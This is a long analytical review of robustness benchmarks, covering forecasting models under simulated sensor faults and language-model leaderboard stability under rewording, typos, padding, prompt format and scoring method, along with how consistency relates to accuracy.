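With the published robustness ranks, the sum of squared rank differences is 2,378, which gives a rank correlation of −0.544. When models are ranked by average error under faults instead, clean accuracy barely predicts their rank in this test, but high clean accuracy isn't a warning sign.

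Zhao and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme configurations dominate the average, which is a fair objection to the 0.05 as well. But half of the configurations involve observation-level faults, which barely change the error, and half involve mechanism-level faults, which often multiply it. The median over all of them falls near the border between the two halves, so it depends little on how large the errors in the worse half get. This would explain why the foundation model Moirai ranks tenth for robustness, although its error under regime change grew more than that of any model except TimesFM and Chronos, the other two foundation models.

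The correlations for the separate faults seem to use faulted error, although the paper describes the same ranking method for these and the overall correlation. Ranking by relative degradation would give about −0.32 for regime change and −0.30 for cascades, instead of the published 0.032 and 0.055. Excluding the three foundation models also suggests that the correlations use faulted error, because the published figures then rise to 0.21 and 0.19, and the recomputed overall figure rises from 0.05 to 0.22.

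Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a model by clean error can be worse than choosing at random where mechanism-level faults dominate. But their correlations for those faults are close to zero, which suggests that choosing by clean error would be about as good as choosing at random.

Much of the disagreement between the rankings comes from two groups. The foundation models did well on clean data and badly on faulted data, while the recurrent networks and TCN, a convolutional network, did the reverse. Among the other 15 models, rho between clean and faulted error is 0.41. This is weak evidence because the two groups were excluded after their results were known, but clean error may still help somewhat in choosing among the remaining models.

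### How realistic the faults are

Every test scores forecasts against the clean future. In the regime-change test, the history shows new conditions, but the future the model must predict continues the old ones. This would be realistic for a meter that had switched to the wrong scale, but in a real grid emergency the new conditions would last for a while, and a model that followed them would be right. The test therefore measures resistance to false changes, and a model that is slow to notice real ones could do well on it.

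*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves out process changes and cascades, partly because the recorded future may no longer be the right answer if a fault alters the process. Working out the right answer can take a detailed simulation of the system.

The severities in *TS-Fault* are also high. Even at the mildest level, the average MSE of TimesFM was 12.3, or 24 times its clean error. Kang and colleagues advise starting attacks on images at a severity that does almost no harm. Following that advice here would require much milder regime changes and cascades. Researchers usually scale these datasets so that each series has a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the overall faulted MSE of TimesFM corresponds to a typical miss of about 13 standard deviations. A simple range check would catch many such forecasts before anyone acted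 on them.

Windmann and colleagues used published records of sensor faults as a guide to their severities. They simulated eight faults:

- a constant offset of up to 0.75 standard deviations
- a signal that shrinks to as little as a quarter of its size
- random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1
- a single spike of up to 7.5 standard deviations
- stretched time
- compressed time
- a sensor stuck at one value
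- a gap in all series that covers up to half of the history

The researchers averaged each model's error over severities from zero to the maximum, then reported its error under its worst fault. They describe the severity limits as standardized stress settings because the records don't show how often each severity occurs in use.

Both benchmarks include the model PatchTST and ETTh1, a set of seven series from an electricity transformer. In *TS-Fault*, PatchTST's average error on ETTh1 with faults was 190 times its error on clean data. In the other benchmark, the worst of the eight milder faults raised its error by 31 percent. The tests also differ in the length of history they supply (336 readings against 96), but a gap this large must come mostly from the faults. A buyer who wants to know how much a bad sensor will reduce accuracy needs to compare a benchmark's faults with the site's own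 records before relying on its figure.

### Rankings under milder faults

Windmann and colleagues compared seven models on four datasets. The table shows how well the clean ranking matches the ranking by worst-fault error. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula for the two leading models, using the share of histories that contain the fault.

| Dataset | Spearman's rho | Lowest clean error | Lowest worst-fault error | Break-even share |
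|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.11 | GRU | GRU | none |
| Wind turbine | 0.71 | ModernTCN | GRU | at most 26% |
| ETTh1 | 0.64 | PatchTST | DLinear | 28% |
| Freeway traffic | 0.71 | PatchTST | ModernTCN | 80% |

The air-quality ranking changed the most, but it was the only one in which the same model stayed first. A buyer who chose the air-quality model with the lowest error on clean data would also have got the best one for faulted data.

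On the traffic data, missing values changed which model had the lower error, but the change would rarely matter. PatchTST had an MSE of 0.453 on clean data, against 0.575 for ModernTCN. With missing values, PatchTST had 0.759 and ModernTCN 0.728. PatchTST is therefore the better choice unless at least about four in five input histories have missing values. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, PatchTST also led under faults.

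All eight faults are observation-level. The air-quality result shows that such faults can scramble a ranking, so the distinction between observation-level and mechanism-level faults can't fully explain the results in *TS-Fault*. The mechanism-level faults in that paper were also far more damaging, so we can't separate the effect of the kind of fault from that of its size. The correlations from the milder test are also imprecise because there are only seven models per dataset.

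Foundation models again had trouble, though on a much smaller scale. Chronos-2, a successor to one of the three foundation models in *TS-Fault*, had the largest relative degradation on ETTh1 and the traffic data, where stuck sensors raised its error by 45 and 91 percent respectively. On clean wind-turbine data, its error was slightly higher than if it had just repeated the last value.

Some of the damage may depend on whether missing readings are marked as missing in the model's input. Windmann and colleagues filled each gap with the last valid reading, without marking the filled values. *t₀* (2026) tested three newer foundation models, including Chronos-2, with gaps marked as missing. Forecasts for many fast-changing operational series barely worsened, even with up to 75 percent of readings missing. On a series of COVID deaths, however, removing 75 percent of readings at random multiplied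 the forecast error by 4.4 to 6.5.

Scattered gaps harmed all three models more than the same number of missing readings in blocks. The researchers had not expected this. The models process history in short patches, and scattered gaps damage every patch, while a block leaves most of them whole. A tester who simulates only long outages could underestimate the effect of an unreliable radio link that loses single readings.

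### Why recurrent networks may resist

A GRU's design limits how far a bad reading can move its forecast. At each step, the network updates every number in its internal state by the rule

new state = z × old state + (1 − z) × candidate,

where z is between 0 and 1 and the candidate is between −1 and 1. If the state starts between −1 and 1, it stays there however extreme the input is. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves this bound for a GRU whose output is a weighted sum of the state plus a constant. Such a forecast can never exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values plus the size of the constant. The LSTM in *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) has a similar structure. A linear model such as DLinear has no such limit, so making a reading a hundred times larger makes its contribution to the forecast a hundred times larger.

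An experiment by Windmann and colleagues fits this explanation. They added RevIN to the GRU, which rescales each history by its own average and spread and reverses the scaling on the forecast. A faulty reading can then change the scale of the forecast, so the fixed limit no longer applies. With RevIN, the GRU's relative degradation under its worst fault rose on all four datasets. On the wind-turbine data, the increase in error over clean data was 6 percent without RevIN and about 45 percent with it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and faults this mild may never have pushed the original GRU near its limit.

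A forecast can be bounded and still be inaccurate. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) gives a condition on an LSTM's weights that guarantees more than a bounded forecast. If the weights meet it, the influence of the LSTM's starting state fades, and the size of the inputs limits the size of the state. An LSTM trained only to forecast well may not meet this condition.

The recurrent networks may degrade little under faults because they make little use of their input history. A model that ignored its history would not degrade at all. On clean ETTh1 data, the GRU in the milder test had a higher error than simply repeating the previous day (0.664 against 0.634). But on the wind-turbine data, the GRU was nearly as accurate as the best model and still degraded the least under faults, so poor use of the history can't explain every case.

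### Choosing between versions of one model

Versions of the same model with similar clean error can differ widely in robustness. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the air-quality data with many combinations of settings and found 14 versions whose clean validation error was within 3 percent of the best. Under their worst faults, the errors of ten versions rose by about a third on average. The errors of the other four, which shared a larger network width and a high learning rate, more than doubled on average, and a single spike was enough to cause this. In one of three repetitions of the procedure, the version with the lowest clean validation error was also the most fragile, and its error rose to 3.5 times its clean level.

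One remedy is to add faults to the validation data and choose the version with the lowest error under the worst fault. Windmann and colleagues tried this on seven methods for making forecasters more robust, including adversarial training, averaging several models, and RevIN. It changed the chosen version in 18 of 28 searches, but their conclusions about the methods stayed much the same. Adversarial training still helped most clearly on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, and RevIN still tended to make models more sensitive to faults. For those two methods and averaging, the effect on relative degradation kept the same direction in 10 of 12 cases and was close to zero in the other two.

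Clean validation was therefore good enough to judge the methods, though it often missed their most robust versions. On the air-quality data, training on simulated faults reduced the ratio of worst-fault error to clean error by 0.039 with clean validation and by 0.090 with faulted validation. On the traffic data, the reductions were 0.025 and 0.065. Averaged over all seven methods, clean error did not increase on any dataset. A buyer can expect similar gains only if the validation faults resemble those the sensors will have.

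## Language models and reworded questions: how far leaderboards move

Public leaderboards rank language models by their accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU. How far the ranking moves when testers alter the questions depends on the type of perturbation, as it does for forecasting models given faulty sensor data. It also depends on how a program decides whether a written answer is right, which isn't a problem for forecasting models because they output numbers.

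### One question in three forms

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote benchmark questions in two ways. In the lexical version, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the syntactic version, it rearranged the parts of a sentence but kept the words, for example by making an active sentence passive. One MMLU question describes an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow and asks which of four approaches expresses it.

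| Version | Maslow's idea | Right answer | One of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "some motives are more imperative to survival than others" | Hierarchy of needs | Homeostatic regulation |
| Synonyms | "some motivations are more crucial to existence than others" | Ladder of necessities | Equilibrium regulation |
| Restructured | Same words, but the idea now comes first and "was proposed by Abraham Maslow" follows | Hierarchy of needs | Homeostatic regulation |

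Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on all three versions. They did the same with SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA, where a model writes advice on 20 clinical cases and another language model grades it against medical guidelines.

| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop when restructured | Kendall's tau with synonyms | Kendall's tau when restructured |
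|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percent correct) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, in percent) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Scores fell most on MMLU with synonyms, but the ranking hardly changed. The 23 models form 253 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.98 means about 3 pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.87 means about 16 did.

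Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle, which is a strong word given that 16 of 253 model pairs changed order and most of the movement was among models with nearly equal scores. On SQuAD with synonyms, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th, but the four models that overtook it had started within 0.4 points of it. GPT-OSS-120b came first on MMLU and AMEGA in all three versions. On SQuAD scored by exact match, Mistral Large led Gemini 2.5 Flash by four questions in 1,000 on the original version and trailed it by five with synonyms. Both gaps are small enough for a buyer to treat the two models as tied.

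The drop of 7.72 points probably overstates how much the models depend on familiar wording. The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms, but here it replaced "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities". This made the question harder for anyone who knows the theory by name.

Larger models lost more points on MMLU with synonyms (the correlation between the logarithm of size and the drop was 0.84), but fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA (−0.47 and −0.67). The MMLU result is partly a floor effect, because guessing among four options gives about 25 percent and Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 25.7 percent, was already almost at that level. GPT-OSS-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-4B each lost 9.7 points, but this was 16 percent of the larger model's margin over guessing and 24 percent of the smaller one's. These results are therefore a poor reason to choose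 a small model, and it may still be true that models that perform a task better are also more robust on it.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of perturbations, in four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, missing short words, and words split in two or run together
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text
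- added text, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

They also checked whether the reworded questions could still be answered. Among 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes, a language model judge flagged five as having lost essential information. On a smaller sample, its labels matched those of human experts 94 percent of the time.

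The table gives clean accuracy and the drop under the most damaging perturbation in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level (points) | Padding (points) | Added text (points) | Paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
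| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. The typos were severe, however. By default, the program selects each word with 50 percent probability, then alters each character in the selected words with 50 percent probability. Few customers type that badly, so these drops are better read as stress-test results than as a forecast. In a separate test on two of the models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose.

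Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, which seems to contradict the synonym results. Llama 3.3 70B, which was in both studies, lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, but only 0.8 points across six benchmarks when GPT-4o paraphrased the vocabulary. The benchmarks differ, but the larger drop is more likely due to the synonym program also rewriting the answer options, including technical terms, while GPT-4o paraphrased only the questions. *perturber* (2026), which describes a shared service for altering test questions, warns that each study builds its own perturbations and that small differences between them make the results hard to compare. A buyer should therefore read some of the altered questions before relying on a figure for "paraphrase".

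On tasks that require a longer answer, the effects were sometimes much larger. When words in a programming task were split or misspelled, models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run. The share of tasks Qwen3 32B solved fell from 37.2 percent to 0.9 percent. On grade-school math problems, Qwen3 32B scored 65.1 percent with clean text, against 53.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, but averaged over all the perturbations it scored 41.5 percent against Llama's 55.1 percent. Qwen3 32B is therefore the better choice if fewer than 45 percent of the problems are altered in these ways.

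### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = [variance, across questions, of the average of Y] + [average, over questions, of the variance of Y across versions].

The first term is *item difficulty*, which is large when the model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second is *prompt sensitivity*. If the model gets a share q of a question's versions right, the variance within that question is q(1 − q), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and peaks at 0.25 when it is right half the time. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

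Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 70 percent, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Prompt sensitivity is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the brittleness score is 0.05 ÷ 0.21, or 24 percent.

In the tests, the score was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each version of a question only once, so variation between runs of the same text also counts as prompt sensitivity. The score also depends on the choice of perturbations, since harsher ones raise it.

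An excellent model can have a high brittleness score. If a model always gets 97 of 100 questions right and gets the other three right half the time, its score is 51 percent, more than twice that of the model in the example above. Its results vary very little, but about half of that variation comes from wording. A buyer should look at perturbed accuracy first and use the brittleness score only to find out why that accuracy varies.

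### Six models and thirty-four

Among the six open-weight models, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63 percent of cases, counting any change in order, however small. With six models, swapping two neighbors lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.94. The average rho between clean and perturbed rankings was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, between 0.84 and 0.89 with paraphrases, 0.82 with typos, and 0.63 with line breaks as padding. Typos changed the ranking about as much as three such swaps. When the prompt included worked examples, rho was above 0.9 for every perturbation except the three kinds of padding.

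A larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), found more stable rankings. It tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and on five paraphrases of each question. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and the answer options stayed the same. On MMLU, 28 of the models scored higher on the original wording than they typically did on the paraphrases, and only one scored lower. Yet Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

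Some of this stability comes from the choice of models. Six of the 34 averaged 24 percent, no better than guessing, while the best averaged 87 percent. Of the 561 possible pairs, 168 (30 percent) include one of those six and a better model, and paraphrasing is unlikely to reverse their order. Buyers choose among the top few models, whose scores are closer. Still, the study is good evidence that ordinary paraphrasing doesn't greatly reorder a leaderboard, and the small drops from paraphrasing in *Brittlebench* support this conclusion.

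Some models may have done better on the original wording because those questions were in their training data. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models tended to lose accuracy after rewording on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but the correlation across six benchmarks was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

### How much of the movement comes from scoring

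Earlier studies reported much bigger changes in ranking from formatting alone. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) moved some of 11 models by up to eight places on MMLU by changing the symbols beside the answer options, the position of the right answer or the scoring method. When they shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, Kendall's tau fell to 0.13 (they report it as 0.564, rescaled to run from 0 to 1). None of the models got more than half of those questions right, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

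In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in the prompt. Across 30 characters, the MMLU accuracy of three small models varied by 18 to 29 points, and the choice of character could put any of the tested models first. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?", but its average was 69.3 percent, so the question mark was an unusually bad case. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust.

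A question mark between examples seems unlikely to erase half of a model's knowledge. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this sensitivity to prompt format to rigid scoring. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer strings or look for the answer in a set format. A different prompt can lead the model to express the same answer differently, and the scoring program then marks it wrong.

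Hua and colleagues used 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and option labels but not the questions. They scored the answers both rigidly and with a language model as judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's score under rigid scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with rigid scoring and half a point with the judge.

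The table shows the average Spearman's rho between the model rankings under different templates.

| Benchmark | Four open models, rigid scoring | Same four, model as judge | All seven models, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two middle columns are the fair comparison, because the last column adds three commercial models. Scoring explains nearly all the instability on ARC-Challenge but only part of it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the ranking of the same four models still varied widely. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, rho was already 0.96 without a judge, because the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions.

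Human graders also found some real sensitivity. They checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark and gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73 percent of questions overall, but only 52 percent on GPQA. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their results support this for average scores and many rankings, but about a quarter of the checked questions were still answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

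### Which results survive better scoring

This objection applies most strongly to *Brittlebench*. Its scoring program accepts an answer only if it is inside a particular pair of tags, and padding or a persona could easily lead a model to leave them out. With worked examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so the model probably put many answers outside the tags rather than misunderstanding the questions.

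*Brittlebench* also reports an analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 that leaves out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer. In that analysis, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points, compared with about 5.1 points implied by the main results. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of scoring errors. But it suggests that a buyer should give less weight to the study's largest drops, and to the ranking changes from padding, until someone rescores the answers.

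The results of Kostić and colleagues are more reliable. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the content, so a model had less reason to change the form of its answers. They also scored SQuAD in three ways. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered scores by 4.2 points when only exact matches counted, 3.4 when partial word overlap counted, and 1.8 when answers with a similar meaning counted. The most lenient scoring therefore removes more than half of the drop, although the three scales aren't strictly comparable. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes in AMEGA's rankings, which were at least as large as SQuAD's, because AMEGA uses a language model as grader.

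Lunardi and colleagues also kept the instructions fixed, but they scored each model rigidly, by the token it rated most probable. Better scoring might shrink the drops they found. The objection to rigid scoring is that it makes rankings look unstable, so it casts less doubt on their main result, which is that rankings were stable.

A language model used as a judge is also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rankings under five paraphrases of the judge's instructions. One model ranged from first to fourth place when the judge graded short factual answers from SQuAD 2.0, but the ranking never changed on MTBench's open-ended conversations. Testers should therefore try several wordings of the judge's instructions and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

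Rigid scoring can still be the right choice if the buyer's own software is rigid. A billing system that reads only the text between two tags can't use a correct answer outside them, so for that buyer the drop in *Brittlebench* represents a real failure. If people will read the answers, a judge's score is closer to what they will experience.

Better scoring also doesn't stop a tester from choosing wordings that favor one model. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes a search for small edits that make one model fail while others keep their answers. The edits cut the target's accuracy on MMLU questions by 38 to 44 points. Models used for comparison during the search lost at most 4 points, and models not used in the search lost at most 10. These edits are an attack on a leaderboard, not a sample of normal questions, but buyers have reason to ask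 who chose the wordings in a vendor's comparison and whether they chose them before seeing the results.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Even when accuracy and rankings hardly change, many individual answers can. Suppose that of n questions, a perturbation turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right. Then

change in accuracy = (c − b) ÷ n, while the share of questions whose result changes = (b + c) ÷ n.

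In one example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording easy science questions turned 149 of a small model's right answers wrong and 102 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, a net loss of 47 correct answers, although 251 results had changed. In Spanish, 126 results changed one way and 124 the other, so accuracy stayed almost the same. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, 15 to 30 percent of questions, averaged across models, received at least two different answers across the paraphrases.

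Some of these changes could come from chance or rigid scoring. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tried to exclude both. They asked each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words, and had another language model grade the replies. They then estimated how much change random variation alone would produce and subtracted it.

They call the average absolute change per question *instability*. They also report the average drop on the 10% of questions that the added text harmed most. The table shows some results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

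| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Drop in the worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 had exactly the same accuracy with and without added nonsense words, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 percentage points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. Gains on other questions offset these losses. Adding webpages or earlier, unrelated questions had similar effects. As few as 10 tokens of nonsense caused some instability.

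A tester can't identify the vulnerable questions from the questions alone. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in results had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a question that one model started getting wrong was no more likely to become a problem for another. Ambiguous questions weren't more vulnerable either. A model's uncertainty, measured by how much its answers varied without the added text, weakly predicted how much its results on a question would change, but not whether they would improve.

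The models in the table answered without step-by-step reasoning. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop in its worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, however, raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the drop in the worst-hit tenth.

These changes can also mislead someone testing for a particular fault, such as bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the gender-swap result is not by itself evidence of gender bias. The same comparison can still detect bias, since it showed a clear gender effect when the task was to infer people's occupations from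 biographies.

Average accuracy is still enough for a company that sorts 100,000 emails into folders, because if different wording only changes which emails are misfiled, the total number of errors stays the same.

Average accuracy isn't enough when particular answers matter. Two patients who describe the same symptoms in different words should get the same advice, even if giving them different advice wouldn't lower the clinic's average. A single wrong answer can also spoil the later steps of a task. If each of 50 dependent steps has a 1 percent chance of going wrong because of irrelevant text, the chance of at least one error is 39 percent.

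A product team faces a related risk when it edits the instructions that come before every customer's question. The model's benchmark score may stay at 80 percent while the model starts to get one of the most common questions wrong for everybody who asks it. To check for this, the team can ask the most common questions, and those where a wrong answer would do the most harm, several times each before and after the edit.

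## Language models on mastered tasks: does robustness follow accuracy?

If models stopped depending on wording once they became good at a task, a buyer would have less need to test many wordings. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models questions about tables in 35 formats and found all the models brittle. In February 2026, a team with the same first author offered a more hopeful explanation, arguing that models are unstable on tasks they haven't mastered and become stable as they master them.

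On this view, developers don't have to build robustness as a separate ability. Language models look brittle because researchers mostly test them on difficult tasks, but the same models already answer consistently on older, easier ones. The team concludes that researchers can put less emphasis on measuring robustness, because it is likely to improve along with performance, and that practitioners can already deploy models on the tasks those models have mastered.

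### The evidence for the claim

The team tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The models' average accuracy was 97 percent on IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive), 92 percent on BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions), 76 percent on MMLU, 73 percent on RewardBench (choosing the better of two replies), 61 percent on MMLU-Pro and 45 percent on GPQA.

Each model answered every item in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The noise settings were no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and random characters added at both ends. This gave 129,600 answers.

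The measure of robustness was strict:

consistency = items with the same answer in all 24 configurations ÷ all items.

An item counts as inconsistent if even one of its 24 answers differs from the others. A model guessing at random between two options would give 24 identical answers on about one in eight million items, so luck can't produce a high score.

Across the models and datasets combined, consistency rose by 1.05 percentage points for each extra point of accuracy, and accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in consistency. In ToRR's table data, robustness also rises with average performance, with a correlation of 0.91 calculated from the published scores of the 14 models. ToRR's robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on the same example across the 35 formats. This result is useful support because ToRR uses different tasks and a different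 measure of robustness, and it includes closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team also found that the types of perturbation acted as interchangeable sources of random variation. Changing the wording, the number of examples, the noise or the temperature rarely made a significant difference to average scores, and no single factor explained more than about half a percent of the variance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues likewise found no table format consistently better than the others. If this held generally, a tester could use whichever mild perturbations were easiest to run.

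Robustness doesn't always follow accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found that the effect of a perturbation depends strongly on which part of the prompt it changes, although rigid scoring probably exaggerated some of the differences. Two perturbations that barely change the average score aren't necessarily equivalent, because many individual answers can change while the average stays steady.

### A pooled correlation and a single task

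A buyer usually has one task and several candidate models. The 92.4 percent figure pools easy and hard tasks, so it may be little help in comparing the candidates on that task. The next example uses three models on an easy task and three on a hard one.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95, 96, 97 | 92, 90, 88 |
| Hard | 40, 41, 42 | 40, 38, 36 |

Within each task, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is −1, and the most accurate model is the least consistent. Across all six pairs of numbers, the correlation is 0.996, so accuracy explains 99 percent of the variance in consistency, but only because both are much higher on the easy task.

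The team's data have some of the same structure. About 87 percent of the variance in accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is between datasets, and 13 percent is between models on the same dataset. On IMDB, for example, six of the nine models scored 97 percent. The pooled fit is therefore good evidence that models are more consistent on easy tasks, but much weaker evidence that, of two models on the same task, the more accurate one is more consistent.

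In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. They counted the questions on which a model's results were mixed, for example right under one wording and wrong under another. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and consistency across models on each benchmark. It also includes two ToRR datasets, for which it uses the robustness scores from ToRR's leaderboard.

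| Benchmark | Best model's score (%) | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 95 | 0.98 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 96 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38 | −0.11 |
| WikiTableQuestions (questions about Wikipedia tables) | 92 | 0.98 |
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | 47 | −0.11 |

The evidence here fits the claim that models become more stable on tasks they master better than the worked example might suggest. On the four benchmarks where at least one model did well, the more accurate models were generally more consistent. On the two where even the best model failed more than half the time, accuracy did not predict consistency. However, six correlations across overlapping sets of models can't establish a rule.

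Accuracy and consistency also rose together in the Qwen3 family. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger models did better on both measures. Letting the models reason at length improved both further.

However, these correlations come from models that range from weak to excellent, and a buyer's shortlist covers a narrower range. On MATH-500, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same accuracy (81.1 and 80.7 percent), but Qwen3 8B had mixed results on 9 percent of questions and Qwen3 1.7B on 21 percent. Kostić and colleagues found a similar limit for accuracy itself, since closely matched models could swap ranks after rewording.

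Easier tasks are not always more stable. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered Mistral 7B's score by 10 points on the easier half of a science benchmark and by 6 or 7 on the harder half, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on tasks at three levels of difficulty and found no systematic link between difficulty and robustness. They measured the share of its accuracy that an agent kept, which can stay at 100 percent while individual results change, so their finding doesn't directly contradict a claim about identical answers.

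### How much consistency accuracy guarantees

The 2026 team's results include an exception. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94 percent accurate, within about a point of each other, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have called them equal. But the larger model was consistent on 78 percent of the questions and the smaller one on 56 percent. With 100 questions, that difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Some of it could reflect the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize, because the program compared answers as text.

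Such a gap is possible because consistency, like worst-case accuracy, depends on whether the mistakes fall on the same questions. With 94 percent accuracy over 24 configurations, consistency can range from zero to 100 percent, and it would be about 23 percent if the mistakes were independent. Both gpt-oss models were much more consistent than that, so their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions.

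In general, let a be the accuracy averaged over n versions of each question. Every inconsistent question needs at least one wrong answer, so

consistency ≥ 1 − n(1 − a).

With 24 versions of each question, an average accuracy of 99 percent guarantees consistency of at least 76 percent, but 97 percent accuracy guarantees only 28 percent. Consistency must therefore be high when accuracy is very close to 100 percent. When accuracy is a few points lower, only a test with several versions of each question can show how consistent a model is.

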